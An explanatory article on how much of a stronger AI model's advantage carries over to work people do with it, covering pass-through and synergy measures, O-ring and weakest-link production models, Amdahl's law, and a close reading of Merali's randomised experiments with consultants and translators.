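# How much of a better AI model's advantage survives when people work with it

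## What does it mean for a gain in AI capability to be realised?

The realised gain from a better AI model is the part of its improvement that reaches the work people do with it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, every few months. They publish each model's scores on standard tests, which it completes without human help. In most paid work, a person decides what to ask for, reads the output, keeps some of it and rewrites or discards the rest. A new model can therefore do far better on the tests while the finished report or diagnosis gets only slightly better, or is no better but takes less time.

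Test scores have climbed quickly. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into a single scale. According to Epoch AI, which publishes the index, the frontier (the most capable models available at a given date) has risen 14 points a year on it since September 2024. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

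### Five measures and an invented case

*Standalone performance* is how well a model does a task with no person involved after the request. A person still writes the request, and test designers usually write it more carefully than a hurried office worker would. *Joint performance* is how well a person and a model do the task together.

The joint performance of a person and an AI means little without a baseline. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and used two baselines. *Augmentation* is joint performance minus that of the person alone. *Synergy* is joint performance minus that of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better, so it is harder to achieve.

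Neither comparison involves a change of model. The measure for that is *pass-through*, which is the change in joint performance divided by the change in standalone performance when a better model replaces a worse one. Economists use the term for the share of a change in costs that reaches prices.

The measures can give very different results, as this invented example shows. People working alone score 50 out of 100 on a task. The old model alone scores 60, and the new one scores 80. People score 65 when working with the old model and 69 with the new one.

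| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Model alone | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Person with model | 65 | 69 | +4 |
| Augmentation | 15 | 19 | +4 |
| Synergy | +5 | −11 | −16 |

Augmentation has risen, so the new model helps people more than the old one did. Synergy has gone from positive to negative, so the employer would now get higher-quality work from the model alone. Pass-through is 4/20, meaning that 20% of the model's improvement reached the result.

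Synergy falls because pass-through is low. Once the model alone beats the person alone, the change in synergy equals the change in joint performance minus the change in the model's standalone performance, here 4 − 20 = −16. From then on, any upgrade with a pass-through below 100% lowers synergy, even if people's results keep improving. A headline that people "do worse with AI than AI does alone" can therefore be true even while those people benefit steadily.

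Real scores vary in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one research team that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, an augmentation of 14 points and a synergy of −4. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points. People working with a stronger model can fall much further short of what the model scores alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Pass-through can't be calculated for any of these cases, because each involved only one model.

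Pass-through can exceed 100%, if a better model also prompts people to do their own part better, and it can be negative. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a user study in which improving the AI made the team worse. Alex Moehring, who studies radiologists' use of AI, gives a possible mechanism in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. People tend to treat the AI's opinion as new evidence even though it is based on the same image they have just looked at. A slightly weaker model trained on information the person lacks can therefore produce a better team.

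### Where a gain can appear

A score out of 100 measures quality, but a gain can take other forms, such as speed. Suppose the person in the invented case needed 60 minutes with the old model and needs 40 with the new one. Their output per hour rises by half, while pass-through on quality stays at 20%. A gain can lower costs, if the same result takes fewer paid hours, or increase volume, if people use the time saved to produce more of the same. It can also lead to work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

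A gain can show up in full on one of these measures and not at all on another. The economist Ali Merali ran two experiments with models of different strength, both published under the main title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. In the first, stronger models made translators faster and also improved their grades (Merali 2024). In the second, consultants, data analysts and managers finished sooner with newer models, but the quality of their work was much the same whichever model they used (Merali 2025).

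New kinds of task are the hardest form of realised gain to measure. In *Atria Dawn (2026)*, the developers of an AI system of that name asked their staff how long the human part of each task would have taken without AI. Staff rated 35.3% of tasks in the "task generation" category infeasible without it. These are untested estimates by people building the product. Better data would not remove the difficulty, because there is no sensible baseline for augmentation if a person cannot do the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues left such tasks out of their 2024 analysis for this reason.

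Pass-through is also hard to interpret when the gain is measured in time. A new model may write a draft in one minute instead of two, and the person may finish twenty minutes earlier because the draft needs fewer repairs. Dividing twenty minutes by one gives a pass-through of 2,000%, which isn't a useful figure. Researchers who study speed usually relate the time saved to a property of the model, such as its release date or its *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train it. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability because models tend to improve predictably as it grows. But it doesn't capture improvements in algorithms and data, so a recent model can outperform an older one trained with the same amount of compute.

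### What a score ceiling does to the numbers

A test's maximum score can raise or lower pass-through without any change in how people work. If the graders in the invented case could award no more than 70 points, the new model alone would get 70 instead of 80, while people working with it would still get 69. Pass-through would then be 4/10, or 40%, and synergy would be −1 instead of −11.

The opposite error is to treat low pass-through as evidence that people wasted the new model's advantage when they already scored highly with the old one. An expert who reaches 95 out of 100 with the old model can gain only five more points, so pass-through on the same upgrade cannot exceed 5/20, or 25%, however well the expert uses the new model.

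Theorists sometimes build the ceiling in from the start. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, write the quality of a result as

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx),

where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill at writing requests and x the effort the user spends on them. Quality can approach 1 but never pass it. If each unit of effort costs k, and the user picks the effort that maximises quality minus cost, the best attainable quality is 1 − k/(θs). Doubling the model's capacity halves the remaining distance to the ceiling: from 0.6 to 0.8, say, and with another doubling to 0.9. The second doubling yields half the gain of the first, although the user has responded as well as possible both times. The same formula implies that an upgrade adds less for skilled users, who have less distance left to cover.

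The way people are paid can also limit how much of a gain is realised. Merali's 2025 experiment used grades from 0 to 7 and doubled a participant's pay for any grade of 5 or more. Some of the models, working alone, averaged above 6. A participant who expected a 5 had no financial reason to aim for a 7, and an employer who rewards all "good enough" work equally creates the same situation.

### How researchers compare people with and without a model

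People who choose to use the newest model probably differ in skill or enthusiasm from people who don't, and in a simple comparison of their results, the effects of those differences would look like effects of the model. Researchers can avoid this with a *randomised experiment*, in which they assign people at random to one model, another model or none. The groups are then alike on average, so any difference in their results beyond what chance would produce is due to the model.

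Experiments measure results in different ways, such as grades, minutes or error rates. To compare them, researchers use a *standardised effect size*, most often *Hedges' g*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If individual scores in the invented case had a standard deviation of 20 points, the augmentation of 15 points would be a g of about 0.75. By convention, a g near 0.5 is considered medium. Where a lower number is better, as with minutes or errors, researchers flip the sign so that a positive g always means an improvement.

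*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) that AI agents keep up to date. Its authors warn that standardising gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality to a common unit does not make them equivalent. A manager cannot tell from an average over all of them which one to expect.

Their data also show that studies rarely measure what a pass-through figure requires. Of 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, only 171 come with a score for the AI alone, so synergy is unknown for more than nine tenths of them. Measuring pass-through requires at least two models, a standalone score for each, and the same graders and task throughout. Most experiments compare people who have one model with people who have none, so they can establish that AI helps but not whether a better AI would help more.

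### Three working arrangements

The same person and the same model can do well or badly together depending on who does what.

In the simplest arrangement, the AI *advises* and a person decides, as when a radiologist sees a software prediction beside the scan. Nearly all the older evidence is of this kind. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. In this arrangement, pass-through depends on when people take the advice. Someone who follows the AI on 30% of cases, chosen without regard to who is right, will pass on exactly 30% of any improvement in it. Their score is a weighted average of their own standalone score and the AI's, so it can never beat the better of the two. The people classifying birds did beat the better score, so they had some sense of when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

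In much office work with chatbots, the AI instead writes a draft and a person edits it. Editing can improve a draft or make it worse. If the people in the invented case were editors, their changes raised the score of the old model's drafts by five points and lowered the score of the new model's by eleven, from 80 to 69.

The AI can also do the whole task while a person sets the goal and checks the result, which is called delegation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist whose job has five steps: define the business question, fetch the data, build the analysis, draft the report, and present the findings. The AI can run the middle three as one chain, and the data scientist reads only the final report, without inspecting the data or the analysis. The model's standalone performance then matters far more, because its output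 is the result unless someone rejects or repairs it after the check.

Real work does not divide this neatly. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, uses a five-level scale, from the AI handling the task alone to continuous human involvement. A task can also move along such a scale. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Weiss (2026) describes experts who start by instructing an AI step by step, learn to put their know-how into words as they do so, and hand over the whole task once they can specify it.

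### Three answers

There are roughly three views of how much of a better model's advantage survives when people work with it. The most pessimistic is that those people cap the gain. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this possibility in *Does the O-Ring model hold for AIs?* on Marginal Revolution, where he asked whether a very clever AI working with less clever people ends up producing at roughly their level.

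Others hold that the gain does transfer, though perhaps late. People need time to learn what a new model can do. Jahani and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement from a better image generator to users changing what they asked for. Firms may need longer. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that small improvements in AI can have little effect for a while and then a large one, once the model is reliable enough to justify reorganising the work. They draw on a model by Demirer and colleagues, who include Immorlica, so the two papers are not independent support.

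On the remaining view, the person no longer does most of the work. If an AI can carry out a long chain of steps with one check at the end, human skill at the steps in between no longer limits the result. Cowen expects AIs to handle production alone eventually, but not soon, "if only for legal and regulatory reasons".

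## Does the weakest link decide what a better model is worth?

In October 2024, Cowen asked readers of Marginal Revolution to imagine a production process in which the AIs operate at an IQ of 160 and the people at 120. He wrote that, under the O-ring model from development economics, the whole process performs at about 120 because it is "no better than its weakest link". He reasoned that people may not appreciate the AIs' better ideas, and that human mistakes may make the whole chain less reliable. He allowed that output could be somewhat above 120, since AIs work long hours very cheaply, but he expected the quality of the final product to stay closer to 120 than one might wish. He saw this as another reason to think that AI productivity will spread only slowly.

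If he is right, improving a model that is already better than the people it works with adds almost nothing to the output. Raising the 160 to 200 still leaves the output near 120, so pass-through is close to zero. Whether the O-ring model implies this depends on how it combines the quality of different steps.

### Kremer's production function

The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a formula for processes in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the result. Expected output is

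E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

- n is the number of tasks. In the simplest version, each task has one worker.
- qᵢ is the quality of the worker at task i, meaning the share of the item's maximum value that is left, on average, after that worker has done the task.
- k is capital, such as machinery, and α is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly output responds to it.
- B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if every task went perfectly.

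A q of 0.95 can describe someone who does the task perfectly 95 times in 100 and makes the item worthless the other five times, or someone who always reduces the item's value by 5%. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently of one another and that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good chef.

When workers' quality multiplies, competition brings good workers together in the same firms. In a simple example that ignores capital and scale, two firms need two workers each and can choose from two good workers (0.9) and two poor ones (0.5). If each firm hires one of each, both produce 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 0.90 in total. If one firm hires both good workers and the other hires both poor ones, they produce 0.81 and 0.25, or 1.06 in total. A firm that already has a good worker gains 0.36 by hiring a second good worker instead of a poor one,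 while a firm with a poor worker gains only 0.20, so the first firm can offer higher pay. Kremer uses this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks.

For AI, the same arithmetic means that a better model is worth most to people who are already good at their own part of the work. Firms don't have to compete for a model the way restaurants compete for a chef, because any number of firms can rent the same one. Weak colleagues still reduce the value of an upgrade but don't eliminate it. Kremer calculates that halving workers' quality in two tasks cuts both output and the benefit of improving any other task by 75%.

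### Three formulas, three answers

Suppose a job has two steps. A person does one at a quality of 0.9, and an AI does the other. A new model raises the AI's quality from 0.80 to 0.96, a gain of 20%.

If the qualities multiply, as in Kremer's formula, output rises from 0.72 to 0.864, which is also 20%. If output equals the quality of the worst step, it rises from 0.80 only to 0.90, because the person's step is then the worst. Economists call this a Leontief function, and Demirer and colleagues use this function for their chains of AI steps.

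Other formulas let a good step partly make up for a bad one. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, nothing makes up for the worst step. Below one, the inputs are complements, so each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal shares for the two steps, output is 2xy/(x + y), where x and y are the steps' qualities. It rises from 0.847 to 0.929, or about 10%.

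| | AI at 0.80 | AI at 0.96 | Gain | Pass-through | AI at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities multiply | 0.720 | 0.864 | 20% | 90% | 0.900 |
| Worst step | 0.800 | 0.900 | 12.5% | 63% | 0.900 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.847 | 0.929 | 10% | 51% | 0.947 |

Pass-through here treats the AI's quality at its own step as its standalone performance. When the steps' qualities multiply, pass-through equals the product of the qualities of all the other steps. With five human steps at 0.9 instead of one, pass-through would fall to 59%, although output would still rise by 20%.

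The hard cap that Cowen describes therefore comes from the worst-step formula, not Kremer's. His phrase about the weakest link fits Kremer's formula in one respect, because multiplying qualities that can't exceed 1 never gives a result above the lowest. But under Kremer's formula, a mixed team does better than an all-human one. Suppose an IQ of 120 corresponds to a quality of 0.9 and an IQ of 160 to 0.99. Two people then produce 0.81, two AIs produce 0.98, and one of each produces 0.89, about halfway between. Under the worst-step formula, one of each produces 0.90, the same as two people. Cowen's "nearer 120" holds in Kremer's formula if people keep most of the steps. In a ten-step job, people alone would produce 0.35, AIs alone 0.90, and eight people with two AIs 0.42.

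The gap between 20% and 10% in the table arises mainly because Kremer's formula counts every step in full, while the third formula averages the steps. The elasticity matters less. Improving both steps by 20% would raise output by 44% in Kremer's formula and by 20% in the third. Taking the square root of Kremer's product makes it an average too, and the better model then adds 9.5%. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses this square-root form for a worker with two tasks, and multiplies only across workers. Kremer also considered versions with such diminishing returns, and regarded the choice as an empirical question whose answer differs by industry.

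The elasticity matters more when the AI's contribution has no upper limit, such as the number of designs it can produce in a week. Under the square-root formula, which has an elasticity of one, each doubling of the AI's contribution raises output by 41%, however large that contribution already is. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 1.8, twice the person's 0.9. The person is then a *bottleneck*, a step that limits total output however much the others improve. The labour economist David Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that weak links dominate when the elasticity is below one, and that an elasticity of one "eliminates bottlenecks by construction". Charles Jones (2007), in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, proposed an explanation based on complementary inputs for the income gap between rich and poor countries.

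### What can be said for Cowen's reading

Kremer's multiplication depends on independent mistakes, but people and AIs may well fail on the same cases. Suppose the person fails on the hardest 10% of cases and the old model fails on the hardest 20%. The model then fails on every case the person does, so both steps succeed in 80% of cases, whereas multiplication would give 72%. A new model that fails only on the hardest 4% raises the figure to 90%, and further improvements to the model can't raise it again. This is the worst-step formula, so Cowen's cap is right for work in which cases have the same order of difficulty for everyone.

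His point about reliability holds even when mistakes are independent. With the AI at 0.80, the two-step job fails 28% of the time. At 0.96 it fails 13.6% of the time, and with a perfect AI it would still fail 10% of the time, always because of the person. So once the AI reaches 0.96, all future models together can add only about 4% to output. Cowen remarks that in many safety problems, too, every part has to work for the whole to work.

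Weak links can also limit AIs that work together without people. Cowen suggests that Claude and o1, an OpenAI model of the time, might produce "the worst of both worlds" when working together, because AIs have different shortcomings. Suppose that one model scores 0.99 at calculation and 0.80 at writing, that the other has the opposite strengths, and that a job needs both. Either model alone would reach 0.79. Together they would reach 0.98 if each did the part it is good at, but 0.64 if they swapped parts. So Cowen's outcome requires someone to divide the work badly, which is easy to do when the models are new and nobody knows their weaknesses yet. Long chains of work are a harder problem, because twenty independent steps at 0.96 all succeed only 44% of the time.

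The order of the steps matters too. In a variant of Kremer's model, workers do the steps in sequence, and a mistake destroys all the work done so far. The best workers then take the last steps, where a mistake wastes the most. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. In office work with AI, the person usually does the last step, even when the AI is more reliable.

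One defence of that habit is that a final check can rescue a bad draft. The person and the AI then back each other up, as two pilots do in Kremer's example. If only one of them needs to get it right, a person at 0.9 and an AI at 0.80 succeed 98% of the time. Raising the AI to 0.96 lifts that to 99.6%, which hardly changes output but cuts failures by four fifths. This reverses the weakest-link logic, since an upgrade is now worth more when the person is weak and leaves more mistakes for the AI to make up for. The calculation assumes that the pair can tell which of them is right, and that they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

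Some work doesn't depend on its weakest link. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, the economist Garett Jones contrasts Kremer's O-ring jobs with "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers produce as much as one excellent one. Cheap AI labour working long hours adds output in foolproof jobs regardless of the skill of the people alongside it.

### Advice that people cannot use

Cowen's other reason, that good ideas are lost on the people who receive them, has an exact counterpart in a model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. The title is Steve Jobs's description of computers. In one of their examples, a physician uses an AI to help with a diagnosis, which is correct with probability p. The physician knows a treatment for the diagnosed condition with probability α, an ability that the three economists call *payoff judgment*. Leaving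 the physician's effort aside, the expected benefit is

α × [p × (gain from treating correctly) − (1 − p) × (harm from treating wrongly)].

A better AI raises p, and a physician realises a fraction α of the improvement, so half of it if α is 0.5 and none if α is zero. Because that fraction is fixed, the next model still helps any physician whose α is above zero.

Some of the improvement also goes to saving people effort instead of raising accuracy. As the AI does more of the diagnosing, an extra hour of the physician's own thought adds less, so the physician puts in less effort. Accuracy still ends up higher than without the AI, but lower than if the physician had worked as hard as before.

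Another example in the same paper concerns *opportunity judgment*, the ability to notice that something could be better. A designer improves a product in rounds. In each round the designer spots a possible improvement with probability γ, and the work ends the first time they spot nothing. If each improvement is worth M after costs, the expected total value is γM/(1 − γ). This is M for a designer whose γ is 0.5 and 9M for one whose γ is 0.9. Software that makes each improvement worth 20% more adds 0.2M for the first designer and 1.8M for the second.

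By contrast, the tool replaces skill at carrying out the work. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect improving tools to narrow the gaps between workers at first, and perhaps to widen them later as differences in judgment come to matter more. The next model may make up for a worker's weak execution, but poor judgment about what to improve becomes a greater handicap with each new model. Agrawal and colleagues also argue that better tools can make full automation less likely, because a firm that automates has to specify the judgment in advance.

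### The limit on time

For speed, the weakest-link argument has a standard formula. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented the idea behind it in 1967, to show how little a computer gains from speeding up only part of a program. If a share p of the working time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take a consultant's report that needs ten hours, of which eight go to research and drafting and two to talking with the client. An AI that does the eight hours' work ten times faster reduces the total to 2.8 hours, so the report is finished 3.6 times faster. At 100 times faster the total is 2.08 hours, or 4.8 times faster. Even an instant AI could never make it more than five times faster.

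The second model does its own steps ten times as fast as the first, but the whole job gets only 35% faster. This calculation uses the third formula from the table, with speeds in place of qualities and shares of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of equal ones. When someone does the steps of a job one after the other, the elasticity between the speeds of the steps is 0.5.

With the faster model, the AI's part of the report takes about five minutes, so the person's work now takes up nearly all the time. Cutting the two hours with the client to one would almost double the overall speed, from 4.8 to 9.3 times the original. So a new model that needs less explanation or correction can be worth far more than one that is only faster.

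Amdahl's law also assumes that the size of the job stays the same. Another computer scientist, John Gustafson, objected in 1988 that people with faster machines take on larger problems. If the consultant still spends two hours of a ten-hour day with the client and fills the other eight with research at ten times the old speed, the day's work would once have taken 82 hours, a gain of 8.2 times. The gain is that large only if the extra research takes no more of the client's time and somebody wants it.

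### When people put the freed time into other tasks

Under Amdahl's law, the person's own steps stay the same. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) asked what happens if people use the time automation saves to do those steps better. They kept Kremer's multiplication but applied it to the tasks within one person's job.

The Substack newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. The best plan is to divide the time equally, which gives an output of (ah/n)ⁿ. The firm can instead rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ for a cost r. If it automates k tasks, the worker divides the same hours among the n − k that remain, and output becomes

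θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The effect can be large. In an invented example, a worker has ten hours for five tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds 0.3 to its quality. Two hours per task gives each a quality of 0.6, and output, the product of the five qualities, is 0.6⁵, or 0.078. Then a machine takes over one task and does it at the same quality, 0.6. The worker can now spend two and a half hours on each of the other four, which raises their quality to 0.75 and more than doubles output, to 0.6 × 0.75⁴ = 0.19. Gans and Goldfarb call this mechanism "focus". Automation would raise output in this example even if the machine's quality were only 0.25.

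A better model then raises output by at least the same percentage as the model improves. A 20% rise in θ raises output by 20% with one automated task and by 44% with two, because θ enters the multiplication twice. Cowen starts from the same theory but concludes that the gain is close to zero.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may adopt automation in bundles. Suppose, in the invented case, that renting a machine for a task costs as much as 0.13 units of output. A machine of quality 0.6 adds 0.112 if it takes over one task, which doesn't cover the cost. If machines take over two tasks, the worker can raise the other three to a quality of 1.0, and output reaches 0.36. That is a gain of 0.282 for a cost of 0.26, so the firm automates both tasks or neither. It automates them once machine quality, θ, passes about 0.58. Improving the machines from 0.40 to 0.57 doesn't change this firm's output,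 but a further step to 0.59 raises it from 0.078 to 0.35. Someone who measured pass-through before the switch would find zero, and would badly underestimate the gain from a model that passes the threshold.

The third result is that income from labour can rise under partial automation, because when the automated steps are good, each bit of extra quality in the remaining ones is worth more. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, connects this to a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans's example is a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can give more care to strategy. Cowen quoted the paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* and added that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. That is a stronger claim than the abstract's, which is only that labour income can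 rise. Labour's share would still fall if machine owners' income grew faster.

### What would break the model

In the model, a worker spends no time on a task once a machine does it, but somebody usually has to read what a language model writes. If checking the automated task in the invented case takes one hour, output rises by 60% instead of 144%. If it takes two hours, as long as doing the task by hand, output does not rise.

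The effect also depends on quality rising in proportion to the time spent, without limit. A lawyer with twice as long for a negotiation won't negotiate twice as well. If the additional half-hour per task raised quality only from 0.60 to 0.62, output would rise by 14%.

People may not move their time to where it matters most, either. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026), workers voluntarily spend more time on tasks they enjoy than their employer pays for. Jobs with the same payroll costs can then differ in hours worked and mix of tasks, so wage records would not show where the freed time went.

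Doing one task can also make a worker more productive at related ones. An analyst who cleans the data, for example, understands the results better. *Workflows and Automation* analyses such jobs and finds that automating the first few tasks in a related cluster has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the others. Most of the gain comes when the firm automates the rest of the cluster. Like Gans and Goldfarb, the paper finds that adoption comes in jumps, but it does not find that early automation makes people better at the remaining tasks.

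Whether better-performing workers keep their jobs depends partly on how much more customers will buy. The aleximas newsletter gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. The number of tasks in a job also matters, because a firm saves the whole wage only when it automates the last one, and so has much more reason to automate that task than one of twenty. The newsletter therefore describes truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, as more at risk than management consultants, whose jobs combine seven or eight tasks.

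A reader of the newsletter pointed out that this implies workers whose jobs have many complementary tasks would become steadily more valuable as AI took over one task after another, then abruptly lose their jobs when only one task was left to automate. Gans is less definite. He writes that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker's contribution may still be growing in value while the firm's alternative to employing them also improves.

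## What happens when people are given stronger or weaker models at random?

The most direct attempt to measure pass-through is Merali's 2025 experiment. Merali registered the plan before collecting data, then randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each to one of 13 language models or to a control group without AI.

Most participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. About 90% of applicants failed the screening, and nearly half of those who passed had at least five years' experience in their field. Each participant did a task from their own profession, and the tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Experts in the same field then graded the work from 0 to 7.

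Merali classified five of the nine tasks as *non-agentic*, meaning the participant needed only the text of the task and produced a short document. In one, a data analyst received test results for four versions of an online grocer's checkout page and had to recommend one in a memo of 250 to 300 words. The other four tasks were *agentic* and also involved long documents or other software, such as a spreadsheet for drawing a project timeline. Merali tested the models without people only on the non-agentic tasks, so pass-through on quality can be calculated only for those.

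### The quality result

On the non-agentic tasks, models working alone scored 0.51 points higher for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. Among people with AI, the choice of model made almost no difference, with grades falling by 0.03 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute had no effect, chance would produce a slope at least that large about 85% of the time (p ≈ 0.85).

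Pass-through is therefore −0.03/0.51, or −6%, which is effectively zero. People ended up near 4.3 whether their model scored about 3.5 on its own or between 5 and 6. They added about 0.8 points to the weak models' work and took as much as 1.7 points off the strong models' work.

This resembles the cap that Cowen described, but it is above people's own level. They averaged 4.3 with AI, 0.8 points more than without it. The worst-step formula can still fit this result if the person's step is handling the AI's output (asking for it, judging it and editing it) and people do that better than they write a whole memo. The grading scale didn't cause the cap, because 4.3 is well below the top score of 7.

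The results for time were different. According to Merali, people took about 8% less time for each year newer their model was. At that rate, a task that takes 25 minutes with one model takes 23 with a model released a year later, and an employer gets about 9% more work per hour at the same grade. The newer model would then be worth paying for even if the pass-through on quality were zero.

### How certain is the zero?

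The flat line is based on 167 pieces of work, about 13 per model. The standard error of its slope, a measure of how far the estimate may be off by chance, is 0.155 points. The 95% confidence interval (the range of slopes reasonably compatible with the data) therefore runs from −0.33 to +0.27 points per tenfold increase in compute.

The slope for the models alone is also uncertain, because it comes from only 109 graded answers by 11 models. With both sources of error included and assumed independent, pass-through could be anywhere from about −80% to +65%. Full pass-through is very unlikely. The two slopes differ by 0.54 points, and if pass-through were full, chance would produce a difference that large in only about one in 70 such experiments. A pass-through of one half remains possible. If half the participants had submitted the model's answer unchanged and the other half had ignored it,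 the expected slope would be 0.26, which is just inside the interval. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many people.

Merali's explanation for the flat line is that people settle for a fixed level of quality instead of getting the most out of the model. The average grade of 4.3 casts doubt on the simplest version of this, that people stopped as soon as their work was good enough to earn the bonus. The bonus doubled the $15 fee for any grade of 5 or more, so those people should have averaged at least 5. With one of the best models, people would usually have earned the bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

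Some participants may have thought their work already deserved a 5. Others may have been content with $15 for 25 minutes, which is $36 an hour. The average could also include both people who reached the bonus and stopped and people who fell well short of it. So Merali's explanation could still be right under these pay rules, but only if people misjudged the quality of the work or cared little about the bonus.

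The experiment's interface may also have limited the gain. People used a website built for the experiment that offered only text chat, and Merali notes that the models had far fewer tools than AI companies already sold. This probably matters little for a memo on suppliers, but for the memo on the checkout page, a model that can run code could have calculated the statistics itself.

### The control group in the speed result

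The 8% figure has a problem that the quality result does not. Merali estimated the figure from how long each person took and when their model was released, counted in months from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The calculation included the control group, which was assigned a value of zero months.

Suppose every model, old or new, cut the time people took by 10%. The control group would be at month zero with the longest times, and everyone else would be at later months with shorter times. A line fitted through all of them would slope downwards even though newer models were no better than older ones. The 8% therefore mixes the benefit of having a newer model with the benefit of having any model at all.

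In Merali's other calculation, which excludes the control group, the estimated time falls by 6% for each tenfold increase in training compute. The 95% interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more, and the p-value is about 0.31.

Grades on non-agentic tasks also appear to improve with newer models when Merali includes the control group in the analysis.

| | By release date, control group included | By training compute, AI users only |
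|---|---|---|
| Time taken, all tasks | 8% less per year (p ≈ 0.04) | 6% less per tenfold increase (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Grade, non-agentic tasks | 0.38 points more per year (p < 0.01) | 0.03 points less per tenfold increase (p ≈ 0.85) |

Both outcomes improve in the first column, and neither differs clearly from zero in the second. The contrast between rising speed and flat quality arises partly because the speed figure comes from the first column and the quality figure from the second. Merali does not report a trend by release date among AI users alone, which would be a fairer test because training compute does not capture improvements in algorithms and data. The experiment gives good evidence that most of the stronger models' advantage in quality did not carry over to the finished work, but much weaker evidence that stronger models save people more time than weaker ones.

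The same problem affects Merali's estimate that 56% of the time saved came from greater compute and 44% from better algorithms. Merali gets the second share by subtracting the compute effect from the yearly trend and attributing the remainder to algorithms. The trend includes the control group while the compute effect doesn't, so part of the remainder may be the benefit of having AI at all.

AI may not have saved the average participant much time. People took an average of 26.7 minutes without AI and 25.0 minutes with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet base earnings per minute, which leave out the bonus, were 50% higher with AI, or 81% higher in the comparison Merali prefers, which adjusts for profession and task. Both results can be right because a few very fast workers can raise average earnings per minute. Two people who each take 25 minutes over a $15 task earn $0.60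 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 45, their average time is the same, but their average earnings are $1.67 a minute. So AI may have made some people much faster and barely changed the speed of the rest. Merali's projection that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade starts from the 81% figure.

AI helped less on agentic tasks. Access to a model raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 per minute on non-agentic tasks but by only $0.34 on agentic ones. The yearly reduction in time was 10.7% on non-agentic tasks and 4.8% on agentic ones, and the latter was not distinguishable from zero. A text chat can describe a project timeline but can't draw it in a spreadsheet, so the person still had to do that part by hand. These results are weak evidence about agents that operate the software themselves.

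### Better models did improve translations

In Merali's earlier experiment, by contrast, stronger models improved the quality of people's work. In 2024, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, again with one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute made the translators 12.3% faster, raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and increased their earnings per minute by 16.1%.

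These figures relate the translators' results to compute, not to the quality of the models' own translations, so they can't be used to calculate a pass-through. They can still be compared with the later experiment, where one standard deviation of the grades was about 1.75 points. A gain of 0.18 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute would have been about 0.32 points there, which is above the upper end of the interval for the flat line, 0.27. Unless the translation estimate is too high, the type of work probably makes a difference. The two experiments also used models from different periods, and a translator in 2024 may have had fewer chances to make a good draft worse.

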